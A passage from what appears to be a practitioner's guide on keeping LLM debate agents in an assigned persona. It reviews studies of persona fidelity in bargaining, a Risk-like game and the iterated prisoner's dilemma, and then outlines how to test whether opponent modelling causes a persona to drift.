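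The agents nearly always picked a strategy that matched their persona. Greedy agents chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games, fair agents chose a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless agents chose a generous one in 740 of 899. The amounts were less extreme than these labels suggest, and greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperativeness makes it hard for a model to act very selfishly or very selflessly. Bargaining may also explain part of the greedy agents' moderation, since a greedy agent should prefer $6 to nothing.

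Thinking about the other agent made little difference to the opening offers. With a $10 stake, agents that did so made offers about 16 cents closer to their norms than agents that thought step by step. Agents that did no reasoning came about 14 cents closer than the step-by-step agents, so thinking about the other agent improved on a plain prompt by only about two cents. Responders that considered both sides accepted offers closer to their norms. But most of the effects of reasoning method disappeared when the researchers accounted for the dependence between games in the same set-up, while the effects of the personas largely remained.

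This is fairly good evidence that reasoning about an opponent doesn't by itself displace a simple persona. The prompts asked the agents to infer each other's mental states and did not tell them to win by any means. The study also included no debate long enough for drift to build up.

In a smaller check, three of the researchers read 162 samples of the agents' reasoning and judged whether each was consistent with the agent's persona and decision. Reasoning that covered only the other agent's mind scored lowest. Yadav and colleagues think this is because such an agent focuses on the other agent and never states its own position. The readers often disagreed about whether the reasoning fitted the persona, so the result is tentative. Still, an easy precaution is to have the Kantian restate its own commitment in a sentence whenever it predicts the utilitarian's reply.

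This study is best read in its October 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original. Yadav and colleagues first reported that greedy proposers came closer to human norms when they departed from their persona. They withdrew that finding because their code had compared real choices with combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected analysis, agents almost always come closer to the norm when they keep to their persona.

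The new version also includes a small test of more recent models, with ten games per condition. With a greedy persona, GPT-5.2 averaged only 47–48% of the money against greedy responders. Claude Opus 4.8 split the money evenly with fair and greedy responders but kept 89–90% against selfless ones. So better models do not necessarily play an assigned persona more faithfully, and the same persona can lead to quite different behaviour against different opponents. These lapses occurred with both plain and theory-of-mind prompts, so a builder can't assume that an opponent model caused every one.

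### Personas that affect only the wording

In some agents, the persona influences how the agent talks but not what it does. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) studied this in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* using PERIL, a world-conquest game similar to Risk. They gave models 50 personas, ranging from a geopolitical strategist to a young child laughing at a street performer. Before the game, each persona had to be converted into numerical weights on simple rules, such as "attack if you have at least twice as many units". Ordinary code then used the weights to score possible moves and chose among them at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen.

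The weights were set in one of two ways. In the direct method, the model read the persona and assigned the weights itself. In the other, the model answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned the answers into weights. For example, agreeing with "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" raised the weights on rules that avoid strong opponents and lowered those on rules that confront them.

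With GPT-4 and the questionnaire, personas that sounded like strategic thinkers did better in the game. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs of 1,225 games, compared with 0.08 and 0.05 with the direct method. The questionnaire's advantage was less consistent with smaller models. The final rankings agreed only weakly between the two questionnaire runs (a correlation of 0.28), so the ratings of individual personas are unreliable. Even so, the results suggest that a description in the prompt may have little effect on a model's decisions unless something translates it into choices.

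The code fixed the weights before the game, so no calculation during play could override the persona, but the agent also couldn't adapt. Licato and colleagues didn't give the players an opponent model, so they couldn't test whether one would have shifted the weights away from the persona. A debate harness could use a similar approach by having the model answer questions in character before the debate, such as whether it would ever accept an argument from total welfare. The designer would check the answers and turn them into strict rules for excluding candidate arguments. The opponent model could then choose freely among the rest.

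### Whether play overrides the first instructions

The abstract of *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues) suggests that interactions may eventually override an agent's initial instructions, but the evidence in the paper is weaker than that claim. Four models played 20 rounds against a program that always betrayed them. Agents that could see past rounds all cooperated in the first round, but only 4% of those in the unmodified condition cooperated in the second. Among agents that couldn't see past rounds, cooperation stayed between 25% and 42% throughout.

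These figures show how quickly a model responds to its opponent. They don't show that play overrides an agent's initial behavioural instructions, because the paper reports no comparison between agents with and without them. An agent that stops cooperating with an opponent that always betrays is also playing well. The change would override its instructions only if its persona was to cooperate regardless.

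The experiment suggests one way that drift could persist. After 14 rounds, the researchers removed parts of the record, and cooperation did not recover. They attribute this to the agents' earlier reasoning, which stayed in the prompt. Agents that wrote reflections on the game reduced their cooperation by 8.3 percentage points in the last six rounds, compared with 2.7 for agents that didn't. But the gap was almost as large when the researchers left the record intact. In two of the conditions they kept the latest three or seven rounds, all of them betrayals, so the agents still had good reason not to cooperate.

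It would be sensible to treat an agent's strategic notes as a possible source of persona drift. If an agent with a Kantian persona writes "counting lives is working" after turn three, every later prompt that includes the note encourages it to keep counting lives. Shortening the transcript won't remove that influence if the harness keeps the note.

### Testing the persona with and without the opponent model

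A builder can check whether an opponent model displaces the agent's persona by running the same persona test with the opponent model on and off, using the same opponents and topics each time. A third version that includes the opponent profile but omits the instructions for using it would help separate the effect of the information from the effect of being told to exploit it.

A quiz like the one in the election study is a good start. The harness can ask it in separate calls at turns one, five and ten, using the prompt the agent had at that point, and keep the answers out of the transcript. The quiz should include cases where staying in persona would make it harder to win the debate, such as whether the Kantian would pull the lever if that were certain to win over the audience. An agent may still answer every question correctly and then argue like a utilitarian, so someone also has to read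 the debates.

Ideally, those readers don't know which version they are reading. A language model can help with the sorting, but its verdicts shouldn't be final. In Yadav and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's verdicts on whether a responder's reasoning fitted its persona had almost no correlation with human verdicts (0.03). The researchers found that GPT-4o gave too much weight to the final decision and overlooked incoherent reasoning.

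The builder should decide which changes are acceptable before seeing any results. After a ten-point rise in the win rate, it is tempting to decide that the persona was never meant to be so strict. For the Kantian, the list might look like this:

| Change when the opponent model is on | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Chooses a different Kantian argument | Yes |
| Discusses utilitarianism more often | Yes |
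| Grants a utilitarian premise for the sake of argument, and says so | Yes |
| Rests its conclusion on total welfare | No |
| Changes its verdict on the lever to please the audience | No |

The builder also needs to limit how often the unacceptable changes may occur. Suppose the Kantian abandons its position in 2% of debates without the opponent model and in 10% with it. By the formula used earlier for win rates, detecting that difference takes about 135 debates per version. A smaller test can mislead, because even if the agent stays in character in all of 100 debates, the true rate at which it breaks character could still be as high as 3%.

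The timing of the failures helps identify the cause. If the Kantian already argues from total welfare in its first turn, the cause is probably the instructions or the way the harness ranks arguments. If it stays in character at first but argues from total welfare by turn ten, the builder should check for drift and try repeating the persona near the end of each prompt.
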